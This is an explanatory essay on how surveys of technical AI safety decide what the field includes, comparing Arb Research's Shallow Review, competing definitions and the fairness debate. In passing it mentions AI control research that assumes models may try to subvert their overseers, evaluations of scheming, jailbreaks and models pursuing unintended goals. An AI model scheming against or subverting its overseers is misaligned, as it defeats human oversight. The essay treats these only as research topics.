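# What counts as technical AI safety in overviews of the field

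## What is a field overview, and how does it decide what goes in?

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves that aims to stop them from causing harm. The field has no central journal or agreed boundary. Its results appear in conference papers, preprints, company reports and internet forum posts. Anyone who wants to know what the field contains therefore depends on field overviews: surveys, annual reviews, maps, bibliographies and expert reports that try to describe the whole field.

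Reviewers writing any overview of AI safety must decide what belongs in the field. For example, they must decide whether training a chatbot to follow instructions is safety research or product development, whether to include a study of racial bias in a lending model, and whether a mathematical argument on a forum counts as literature. Careful teams can answer these questions differently and so produce quite different overviews of the same field.

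### Kinds of overview

Overviews differ mainly in who chooses the material and how far a reader can check the choice. In an annual forum review, a small team goes through a year's output and posts a structured list where researchers can comment on it. The best-known example is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* by Arb Research, a small research organisation. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety work is first published, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. Some individuals publish smaller reviews more often. *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (Gasteiger, 2026) is part of a monthly digest, and Gasteiger calls the selection subjective in the digest's tagline.

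In a systematic review, researchers choose their databases, search terms and inclusion criteria in advance, apply the criteria to everything the search returns, and report how many papers remain. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which covers 383 papers, is the main example for AI safety. Academic surveys, such as *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, are less strict. Specialists select the literature they consider important, organize it under their own scheme, and don't have to explain what they left out.

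Expert consensus reports draw their authority from the people involved in them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any particular policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is also an expert consensus report, though it sets out priorities for future research.

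Finally, bibliometric counts measure a field without anyone reading most of its papers. Analysts use keywords or a trained classifier to label articles in a large publication database, then count them by year, country or institution. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University has produced such counts for AI safety.

None of these has become the standard reference. *Methodology*, a page on the Shallow Review's website, lists eighteen other attempts to map the field, including academic surveys, directories of organisations and a funder's request for proposals.

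### The disputed research areas

Six bodies of work account for most of the disagreement about membership.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score well on that prediction. The technique can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better product, so some people hesitate to call it safety research. Arb Research include this type of work under the heading "iterative alignment" and estimate that it occupies more than 500 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time workers count as one), so an overview that leaves it out describes a much smaller field.

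Robustness is how well a model keeps working on noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs. A vision system that misreads a road sign because of stickers on it lacks robustness, and so does a chatbot that reveals forbidden information when a user rewords the question. Engineers would want to fix such failures even if nobody worried about catastrophic harm from AI, so whether robustness work counts as "safety" depends partly on which failures a reviewer has in mind.

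Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network, whose behaviour arises from billions of numbers that no one set by hand. For example, they look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept such as deception. They hope an overseer could use these patterns to catch a model hiding something. The same knowledge may help engineers build more capable models, and some of the work is better described as basic science.

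Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on agency, goals and decisions. One of its problems is to find the conditions under which an AI system that can rewrite itself would keep its goals. Few people dispute that the topic is relevant to safety. The difficulty is that much of the work exists only as forum posts that no journal has reviewed.

AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI, such as a hiring system that marks down applications from women. Reviewers disagree about which harms count as safety problems. A reviewer who defines safety by future catastrophes will leave most of this work out, but a definition based on harm in general gives no obvious reason to exclude it.

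Governance research studies the rules, institutions and company practices that constrain AI. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and distinguishes problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus from those caused by conflicts between AI safety practices and established risk frameworks. Little of this is engineering, but some governance questions need technical answers, such as how an inspector could verify what a data centre is computing. This overlap makes it hard to decide what counts as "technical".

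### Where work drops out

Reviewers can leave a piece of research out of an overview at three points. It may fall outside the overview's stated scope rule, which determines the topics covered. It may be excluded by the source rule, which determines the kinds of publication the reviewers read. If it passes both rules, reviewers may still drop it during screening, when they decide case by case what to keep.

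The distinction matters because an overview can leave work out for different reasons. A journal article on bias in credit scoring may pass a source rule that admits only peer-reviewed work but fail a scope rule limited to catastrophic risk. A forum post proving a theorem about AI shutdown would pass that scope rule but fail the source rule. A preprint on chatbot jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) might pass another overview's source and scope rules, but a reviewer could still exclude it as too close to routine product security.

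The three points also differ in how visible they are. Overviews usually state their scope rule near the top, where readers can challenge it. The source rule tends to appear in a methods section, although in practice it is applied first. If no search retrieves an item, nobody gets to judge whether its topic is in scope, so the search terms can act as a second, unstated scope rule. Screening is the hardest to check because readers normally see only the items that were included.

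### The 2025 Shallow Review

Arb's review is a useful example because the team published its rules, its methods and its list of rejected candidates. The reviewers call their work shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry.

Arb Research define AI safety as technical work meant to keep "future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world". They name five components: capability restraint, instruction-following, value alignment, control and risk awareness. (Control here means getting useful work out of AI systems while assuming that they may be trying to subvert their overseers.) The word "technical" excludes policy, "future" excludes much of AI ethics, "large" excludes minor faults, and "unintended" excludes misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with an AI system. The definition also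 depends on what a piece of work is meant to achieve, which becomes important when the reviewers sort the work.

The review leaves out misuse, policy, strategy, open-source intelligence, resilience and indirect risk, AI rights, and general capability evaluations, meaning tests of how able a model is. It also leaves out "technical policy" and products, a group in which the reviewers place standards, legislation, highly secure data centres and automated cybersecurity. It excludes most capability restraint too, even though that comes first in its list of components. The reviewers describe these subjects as relevant work that they ignore. Elsewhere they give their focus as "technical AGI safety", which is narrower than the title suggests. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human-level ability in all areas.

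The list of exclusions doesn't mention AI ethics, but the review contains almost none of it, partly because of the definition and probably as much because of the search. For the year starting 30 November 2024, the team gathered every paper on the preprint server arXiv with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post filed under AI, the link collections of four people who follow the field (including Gasteiger), several conference and workshop pages, and what they found in a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. A fairness paper that used none of the three phrases, by authors outside the 120, had little chance of reaching a reviewer. The same is true of a robustness paper whose authors see themselves as computer vision researchers.

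The reviewers sorted this material into research agendas, which *Methodology* describes as abstractions that span several papers and organisations. Work can form an agenda because it has similar methods or aims, or because the people doing it work together. The review has about 70 agendas, ranging from Anthropic's tightly organised work on neural network circuits to iterative alignment, which has no leader and whose participants may not think they share a project. Grouping by agenda suits readers who want to know who is trying what, but it works less well for good papers that belong to no agenda. It also makes the counts hard to add up, because a paper can appear under several agendas. For example, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* appears under OpenAI, under evaluations of scheming and under red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

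To build the list, team members collected links by hand during the year and drafted a set of agendas from the previous edition. At around 300 links, the collection was growing too fast, so they built software to crawl the sources and used a large language model to discard irrelevant items and suggest an agenda for the rest. The model systematically left items out, so they had it filter conservatively, went through everything it kept by hand, reclassified the items and added many others themselves. They also asked a model to create new categories based on the papers, but judged the results poor. Ten friends in the field reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and then the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

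According to the account of scope, about 700 of the more than 2,000 links in the raw scrape were included. Other figures given nearby are higher, with over 3,000 links scraped, 3,300 candidates in the published data, and about 800 links in the final review. Arb do not reconcile these figures, which may differ because links were added at different stages. Either way, roughly a quarter to a third of the candidates were included. The public candidate list is more valuable than these counts because it lets outsiders see what the reviewers rejected, which few overviews do.

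The checking missed some errors. One commenter pointed out that three entries for their own group's work had titles that matched no real paper, although the links were correct.

The totals also need care when compared across years, because they depend on how thoroughly the reviewers searched. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and Arb Research attribute the rise to both a growing field and a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grows around 20% a year. If links had grown at that rate, the 2025 review would have had about 360, and most of the increase from 2024 would be due to the more thorough search.

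### Rule and practice

The scope rule excludes misuse and general capability evaluations. Yet the review's *Evals* page has categories for capability evaluations (34 papers), evaluations related to weapons of mass destruction (6), and "AGI metrics" (5). These make up 45 of the 183 entries under evaluations, or about a quarter.

The capability category can reasonably be defended. The excluded item is *general* capability evaluation, which can be taken to mean the ordinary leaderboards that show whose model is best. Tests that warn of dangerous abilities serve a different purpose, risk awareness, which is one of the five components of the definition. Arb Research say capability evaluations are meant to keep laboratories and regulators informed about which security measures are already necessary. Many of the entries fit this purpose, including a dataset of model behaviours that undermine evaluations,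 a study of whether AI agents drift from their assigned goals, and a comparison of techniques for drawing out abilities that a model does not readily show.

Other entries in the same category are harder to defend on these grounds. They include a leaderboard for how faithfully models stick to a source document when they answer questions, a search tool for internet-scale text, and a study of how AI tools affected the productivity of experienced programmers. The category also contains fewer than 34 distinct papers, since at least two items appear twice, several are forum posts, and one is a funder's call for proposals. It looks more like a place for items that didn't fit elsewhere than the result of applying a rule.

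AGI metrics are a harder case, because they explicitly aim to measure progress towards full human-level generality, and it is difficult to think of a more general capability evaluation. GDPval, for example, tests models on economically valuable tasks from real occupations. The stated purpose of AGI metrics is to help predict timelines "for risk awareness and strategy". Risk awareness falls within the definition, but strategy is on the list of exclusions.

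The defence fails for the weapons category. The category's stated purpose is to identify when models could accelerate weapons development or misuse, and the rule excludes misuse. Developers do not intend their models to help build weapons, but the same is true of nearly all misuse, so if the rule counted such harm as unintended, it would exclude almost no misuse.

The weapons category is not the only exception. The *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* page covers classifiers and monitors that run alongside a deployed model, and lists monitoring for misuse among their purposes. The unlearning agenda seeks to remove knowledge from trained models, including knowledge of virology and hacking. In the Alignment Forum copy of the review, Arb Research add a more categorical exclusion: "We don't cover security or resilience at all." Yet the review lists a Google DeepMind paper on Gemini's security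 safeguards and a benchmark for cybersecurity operations.

The most likely explanation is that the team searched for anything labelled AI safety, a label many researchers who study misuse also use. The search therefore returned their papers too, and reviewers included the ones they thought worth knowing about. If so, the exclusions mostly describe what the team didn't search for, rather than what it would reject. That is a defensible way to run a review for working researchers, but "we ignore" is the wrong description of it. The six entries on weapons are also weak evidence of how much weapons-related evaluation took place in 2025, because nobody tried to find it all. The 57 entries on red-teaming are probably a better guide, though still a rough one.

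The reviewers also miss work that they cannot read. They use only public information, and they concentrate on papers and blog posts rather than privately circulated documents and chat servers. They say they try to include early-stage work that is still hard to explain, but generally fail and mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which one can already write a paper. This matters most for theory, because someone trying to work out the right question may have nothing to show for a year, while an evaluation team can publish each new test. Three organisations that Arb believe to be active, including the start-up Conjecture, appear in a separate list at the end because they had no public output. Arb therefore warn that the omission of a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about its relevance.

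### Later editions

The 2025 review is the third in a series. The account technicalities posted the two earlier editions on LessWrong, the first as a review of "live agendas in alignment & safety" and the second under the current title. No fourth edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the series may be continuing. The 2025 edition covered work up to 30 November of that year, so a 2026 edition on the same schedule would only now be due. Gavin Leech, Arb's founder, also lists the annual review on his CV as running from 2023 to the present.

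In reply to a comment on the 2025 edition, the team said they were thinking of making the review real-time instead of annual. They expect the field to outgrow a list compiled by hand, even with help from language models. The existing website lets readers browse the 2025 data but is not a live version of the review. With a continuously updated review, readers would not have to rely on information up to a year old. The review would also need dated snapshots, because without them nobody could tell whether a change from one year to the next came from the research or from a reviewer's change of mind.

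## Which definitions of AI safety are in use, and what does each let in?

Arb Research's definition of AI safety, which covers large and unintended effects of future systems, is one of several in use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three. Under the broad definition, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The catastrophic definition restricts the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The engineering definition makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep systems such as aircraft and power stations from hurting people. Under this definition, work counts to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating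 their likelihood.

Arb's wording is closest to the catastrophic definition, though "large" is a lower bar than "catastrophic". The broad and catastrophic definitions depend on a project's purpose, while the engineering definition depends on its methods. A theorem about why intelligent agents might seek power can therefore meet the broad and catastrophic definitions but not the engineering one.

### What researchers profess and what they apply

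Harding and Kirk-Giannini believe that many researchers profess the broad definition but work with a narrower one. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are using, and its operative concept, which they actually apply to particular cases. For example, a journal editor might sincerely welcome all good economics but reject every paper that lacks a formal model.

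As evidence that the broad concept is manifest, they quote Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the US AI Safety Institute, the opening of the Wikipedia article on AI safety, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda. None of these passages mentions catastrophe. As evidence for the narrower concept, they quote a later line of the same Wikipedia article, which gives existential risk special weight, and a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues that emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". They add the Alignment Forum's account of its purpose and an introduction to the field in which Bowman uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably.

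These quotations show that both descriptions are common. They are weaker evidence of a gap between what people say and what they do, because definitions and mission statements are also things people say. The best evidence of that gap here is Bowman's usage and a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who concluded that practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. A record of what reviewers accept and reject would be better. The Shallow Review provides one, but there the practice is broader than the stated definition, not narrower. Arb Research state a narrow rule and then include weapons evaluations that the rule excludes.

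The professed definitions are also narrower than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own. The definitions in *Concrete Problems* and from the Georgetown centre, like Arb's, cover only what is *unintended*, and so exclude misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) likewise defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, which includes existential threats. A project to stop criminals from using chatbots for fraud would count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but probably not under any of these.

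### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, rather than relying on how the term is used. They judge each candidate by whether it explains what makes the field's standard research programmes parts of one field, and whether adopting it would help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

The broad definition of AI safety covers work that aims to prevent harm from AI. It therefore includes both philosophers who ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power and engineers who build detectors for abnormal inputs, although their work appears to have little in common.

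They then argue that the catastrophic definition draws the field's boundary in the wrong place. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and techniques such as adversarial testing or training on human preferences have no deep connection to catastrophe. Large and small harms can also share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. They reject the engineering definition because it excludes philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license large models. They conclude from these two cases that any narrower definition would hide such continuities, and any wider one would admit projects that are unrelated to harm and have nothing in common.

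For the second criterion, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One chooses projects and consults experts purely according to expected harm reduction. Another does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. Both restrictions rule out some good projects in advance, so they expect the unrestricted community to prevent more harm. They add that under the catastrophic definition, anyone who studies present systems must argue that their results will carry over to future systems, and in practice only people who already accept that definition will bother. Companies could also exploit the definition by talking about distant risks while resisting regulation now.

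Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority in the unrestricted community. They say the community will still fund this work if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, but they suspect that it does not.

Even the broad definition excludes a good deal of work, including some of AI ethics. Work on whether an institution has the right to use an algorithm to make decisions about people is about power and legitimacy, and is not naturally described as harm reduction. Work on accountability is mainly about getting justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed. Some researchers value transparency for its own sake, or want to help a rejected applicant understand and challenge a decision, and neither aim requires preventing future harm. The definition also leaves out projects that use AI to improve people's lives, such as new forms of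 political representation, and research on whether an outcome is harmful at all or whether anyone can measure the harm, which includes some debates about algorithmic fairness.

### Does the argument work?

The claim about unity is most convincing where projects share a cause or a technique, as with hate speech and bomb-making, and less convincing at the edges. A common aim unites AI safety roughly as it unites public health, where virologists and sewage engineers both prevent disease but seldom need to read each other's papers. That kind of unity may help a funder, but it is less useful to a reviewer, who needs to group comparable work. The broad definition also makes the field enormous. Almost any deployed AI system can hurt somebody, so the definition includes the testing of medical scanners and the working conditions of people who label training data.

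The argument from continuity would also imply that chemistry and biology should be one discipline, since they shade into each other and share molecules and instruments. Few people accept that conclusion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show that a sharp line between catastrophic and ordinary harm would be somewhat arbitrary, but this doesn't show that drawing one is useless.

One of their objections to the catastrophic definition also applies to their own broad definition. They object that two teams could run the same experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would count. But the broad definition would also separate two teams that made the same improvement to an image classifier, counting only the one that was trying to reduce harm. Any definition that depends on aims, including Arb's, has this problem.

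The practical argument is the weaker of the two, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the unrestricted community is good at reducing harm. Real researchers who adopted a broad name might still choose projects by fashion or by what is easy to publish. The comparison also leaves out everyone outside the field. If AI safety specialised in catastrophe, AI ethics researchers would still exist, with their own conferences and funders, and a division of labour might prevent more total harm than a merger. A better point is that officials who ask for "AI safety" experts may hear only from people who study catastrophe. This empirical claim is plausible, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend it with reasoning rather than data about who gets consulted.

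Someone can accept the whole argument without concluding that one overview should cover everything. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendations are for institutions. They say that the same venues should publish both kinds of research, AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders should consider projects that never mention catastrophe. A reviewer can still cover one part of the field, just as one can review heart surgery without the rest of medicine, but the argument counts against presenting that part as the whole. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that it applies to any attempt to carve out a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label, so renaming the subject "AGI safety" would not answer them. Arb comes closer to answering them by listing relevant work that it leaves out. An overview of *technical* safety needs a further limit in any case,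 because the broad definition covers law and philosophy as well as engineering.

### The case for a narrow definition

The strongest argument for a narrow definition is that it serves the shared goal of reducing harm better than a broad one. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on extinction risk, who wants different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. Yudkowsky argues that these are different risks and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, similarly argues that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

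An auditor can test a bank's lending model today by comparing its decisions across groups of applicants. Nobody can run the equivalent test on a system that doesn't exist yet, so researchers who study such systems need other methods and standards of evidence. A narrow field can develop those standards. A narrow definition also helps readers see when a problem is being neglected. If an overview counted every fix to a commercial product as AI safety, its total could grow quickly even if work on loss of control didn't grow at all.

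Albergotti also argues that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, would probably do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions. One attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting worried that a definition covering both bioweapons and content moderation would make all of AI safety look partisan.

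These are good reasons to use separate names, but they don't settle which group should keep the name "AI safety". Under Aguirre's rule, people worried about extinction should say "extinction". Albergotti also quotes Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. She replies that safety work on algorithms was always broad and that others are now trying to narrow it. Governments can also narrow it in a way that neither side wants. When the US and UK began to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter in early 2025, experts told Axios, in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), that a narrow reading might leave out bias.

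Another defence of the narrow definition is that talk of extinction focuses attention and funding. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, replies that such focus is valuable until it crowds out other approaches or erodes public trust. That is a reason to fund several kinds of work, whether or not they are all called AI safety.

### Concept creep

Part of this dispute is about who used the word "safety" first. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from safety science, which used the word before either side did. They take the definition that dominates in industry, rather than defending their own, and examine how far talk about AI has moved from it.

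In safety science, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The level of acceptable risk varies between industries and uses, so the same system can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. Harm includes damage to property, the environment and human health, which practitioners have traditionally taken to cover death, physical injury and severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli use this definition as their baseline partly because AI researchers have borrowed methods from safety science, and partly because it underlies industrial standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. They acknowledge that safety scientists have other definitions.

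"Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. It has two forms. In horizontal creep, a concept spreads to new kinds of thing, as when "bullying" came to include adults' behavior at work. In vertical creep, the threshold for applying the concept drops, as when people began to call unrepeated or unintentional acts bullying.

Fearnley and Habli find both forms in AI. The vertical kind appears where safety comes to include users' moods and general mental wellbeing, as when researchers propose mental-health tests for chatbots. The horizontal kind has added existential risk and systemic injustice, such as discrimination and damage to democratic institutions. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), for example, listed biased outputs among the properties relevant to safety. By the engineers' baseline, both additions stretch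 the word "safety", so people who want to keep bias out of AI safety and people who want to keep extinction out can each correctly accuse the other of stretching it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic definition is as old as the phrase "AI safety". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of how far the two communities work apart, likewise traces the field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So although existential risk came late in the history of safety in general, it was part of AI safety early on. This is consistent with Fearnley and Habli's account, which they note tracks the move from safety in general to AI safety as well as change over time. But because the order depends on which history is used, which definition came first cannot settle who has the better claim to the term.

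Extinction is also an odd example of a new *kind* of harm, since death is the central case in the baseline. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk includes the loss of human agency and autonomy, which does look new. The rest is a familiar harm at an unprecedented scale. The difficulty for safety engineers is probably in estimating its likelihood, because there are no accident records to work from.

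Fearnley and Habli argue that the expansion encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm, and to say which ones they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They also say it has split the field into factions and threatens to overload it. Combining safety with other desirable properties can make it easier to pass off general improvements as safety gains. They warn that the concept becomes useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that keeping strictly to the old definition would miss real harm. They ask researchers to state which concept they are using, which for an overview means publishing its rule for what it includes.

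### The engineering tradition

Some safety engineers want to restore the older meaning. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established terms and methods with vague ones and so lowering the standard that military AI must meet.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the technical version of the complaint. Engineers separate system requirements, which state what a system should do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause. For a self-driving car, getting into the correct lane for a turn is a system requirement, and doing so without forcing other drivers to brake or swerve sharply is a safety requirement. Khlaaf classes value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue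 human values, as a system requirement and denies that it is part of safety, since a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people. The paper does treat biased output as an example of a hazard, with a severity and a likelihood. This is nearly the reverse of the Shallow Review, which includes value alignment among its five components of safety and hardly mentions bias.

The reversal is only partial, because Khlaaf also counts failures that arise while a system is trying to meet its intent as safety concerns. A model that pursues a goal nobody gave it has failed in this way, and much alignment research is about such failures. Khlaaf's argument therefore weakens the claim that a system is safe because it is aligned, more than it supports dropping alignment research from an overview.

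*The AI Safety Paradox*, by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), is an example of an overview from this tradition. They wrote it for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that is concerned with the safety of engineered systems and also co-funds the centre behind Fearnley and Habli's paper. They analysed 333 sources, including journal articles, preprints, news reports and social media posts, after a search limited to 20 days. They say the meaning of safety in AI is disputed, and instead of redefining it they examine critical infrastructure, worker safety and environmental safety. These three domains closely match the baseline of property, health and environment.

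Within those domains, however, the review goes well beyond the baseline. Coldicutt and colleagues take a sociotechnical approach, considering both the system and the people, institutions and resources around it, and they follow AI back through its supply chain. They therefore discuss data labellers in Kenya who earn as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours, data centres in places short of water, and biased decisions in financial services. They also report an estimate that autonomous electric vehicles could cause 8% more greenhouse gas emissions over their life cycle than ordinary electric ones, because easier travel leads people to travel more. The "paradox" of the title is that AI often improves safety for one group while harming another. By Fearnley and Habli's measure, this is concept creep in both directions, and it occurs within the engineers' own tradition.

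The review has one short passage on loss of control, the central concern of the catastrophic definition. Coldicutt and colleagues connect it with future existential risk, but say that AI agents have made smaller, local losses of control a more pressing problem. The review has no section on interpretability, RLHF or agent foundations. This review and Arb's are both overviews of "AI safety", but they have almost no literature in common.

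The difference comes partly from how each team defines safety. A companion paper, *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), treats safety as something that emerges across the whole supply chain rather than as a fixed property of a system. If this is right, research on a model alone cannot establish that its use is safe. Technical research would still have value, but an overview of it would describe only one part of safety.

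### Eight projects under three definitions

The table applies the definitions, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini state them, to eight projects, so the engineering column classifies projects by their method. Khlaaf would include less alignment work, and Coldicutt and colleagues would include more work on labour conditions. Where the answer depends on the researchers' aim or framing, the cell gives the condition that decides it.

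| Project | Broad: reduces any harm from AI | Catastrophic: prevents future catastrophe | Engineering: uses safety-engineering methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and correcting racial bias in a lending model | Yes | No | Only if the team treats bias as a hazard and assesses its risk |
| Making a road-sign reader resistant to stickers | Yes, if the aim is to prevent accidents | Only if the team wants lessons for future systems | Yes |
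| Using RLHF to make a chatbot refuse requests for bomb-making instructions | Yes | Only if the target is large-scale harm from more capable models | Only if the refusals answer a hazard that the team has identified and assessed |
| Searching a model's internal activity for signs of deception | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to catch dangerous future models | Only if the results feed into a risk assessment or safety case |
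| Proving when a self-modifying agent would keep its goals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designing a licensing scheme for models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to prevent catastrophe | No |
| Documenting pay and psychological injury among data labellers | Yes, if the aim is to improve conditions | No | No |
| Asking whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm decide welfare claims | No | No | No |

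## Does research on fairness, bias and ethics count?

Correcting racial bias in a lending model counts as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, but the Shallow Review includes almost nothing of the kind. Amodei, Olah and colleagues already treated fairness separately in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their paper was about "accidents", meaning cases where a designer had a task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but considered these a different class of problem.

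"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy near its end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The heading treats fairness as part of safety but not as part of the paper's own subject. Elsewhere, Amodei and colleagues remark that public discussion often uses "AI safety" to mean reducing accident risk, which would exclude fairness from safety altogether. People on either side of the dispute over whether fairness counts as safety can therefore cite the paper. Amodei and colleagues did not argue that fairness matters less, and they expected the related topics to overlap fruitfully with their own.

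Technical overviews have since included other items from that list. "Transparency" meant what researchers now call interpretability, a core topic in these overviews. "Security" meant what an attacker can do to a machine learning system, which the Shallow Review covers under red-teaming. Overviews still mostly leave out fairness, so the 2016 division can't fully explain its exclusion.

One proposal in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concerns both safety and fairness. To study how models cope with unfamiliar inputs, Amodei and colleagues suggest building a speech recogniser that signals when its output is uncertain, and testing it on noisy and accented speech. If a recogniser gives wrong transcriptions with high confidence for people with certain accents, that is an accident by the paper's definition and also a typical fairness complaint. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024)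 matches three of the original problems to real-world cases and looks for aspects that the technical framework misses.

Later overviews differ on whether fairness counts. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* lists fairness first among seven challenges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement other efforts such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That scope does not explicitly exclude bias, but an ordinary hiring system that marks down women is hardly a frontier risk.

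### The case for including it

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a *Science* editorial, Lazar and Nelson (2023) make the best-known argument for a wider field. They observe that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They argue that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach, like that of Coldicutt and colleagues, can limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

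If Lazar and Nelson are right, adding a chapter on fairness is not enough, because research on models alone is an incomplete defence even against catastrophe. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* applies the same idea to RLHF and concludes that people need to negotiate safety criteria where a system is used, and that both organisations and models have to change.

A more technical argument came from a workshop at Stanford in November 2023 for safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe a talk by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who started from a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose a person cares about several features of an outcome but can give an optimiser a target that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, optimisation eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off, because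 the optimiser sacrifices the missing features to get more of the others. This result is a standard reason to worry about slightly wrong objectives.

Hadfield-Menell then applied the same mathematics to a group of people, each of whom cares about a different feature. If the designers of a recommender system ignore what one of these people wants, that person ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing out on the benefits. A basic argument for AI safety is therefore also an argument about excluding people. But the proof assumes that the features are independent. People whose interests overlap with those of the included groups may get some protection, and audience members questioned how well the formal result fits real systems.

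The two fields also share techniques. RLHF depends on whose preferences developers collect, so a narrow group of raters can make a model less useful to everyone else. At the same workshop, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment with a related method, in which a model learns from a written list of principles. About 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, voted on principles and proposed new ones. Ganguli's team then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The two performed equally well, but the model trained on the public's list scored slightly better on a test of social bias. This difference is a measured effect of a training method that overviews of technical safety already cover.

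*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers and finds many overlaps between AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers in both fields try to elicit human values and build them into systems, study how to make models forget data, and worry that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to. Safety researchers have produced more work on hostile inputs, but papers on jailbreaks now appear at ethics conferences too.

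### The case for treating it separately

Ethics and safety researchers often ask different questions about the same topic. An ethics researcher who studies explanations may want to know whether a rejected loan applicant can understand the decision and do something about it. A safety researcher is more likely to ask whether a model's internal activity reveals what it is about to do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that only the ethics papers discuss participatory methods, in which affected people help design a system, while most work on the internal circuits of neural networks appears only in the safety papers.

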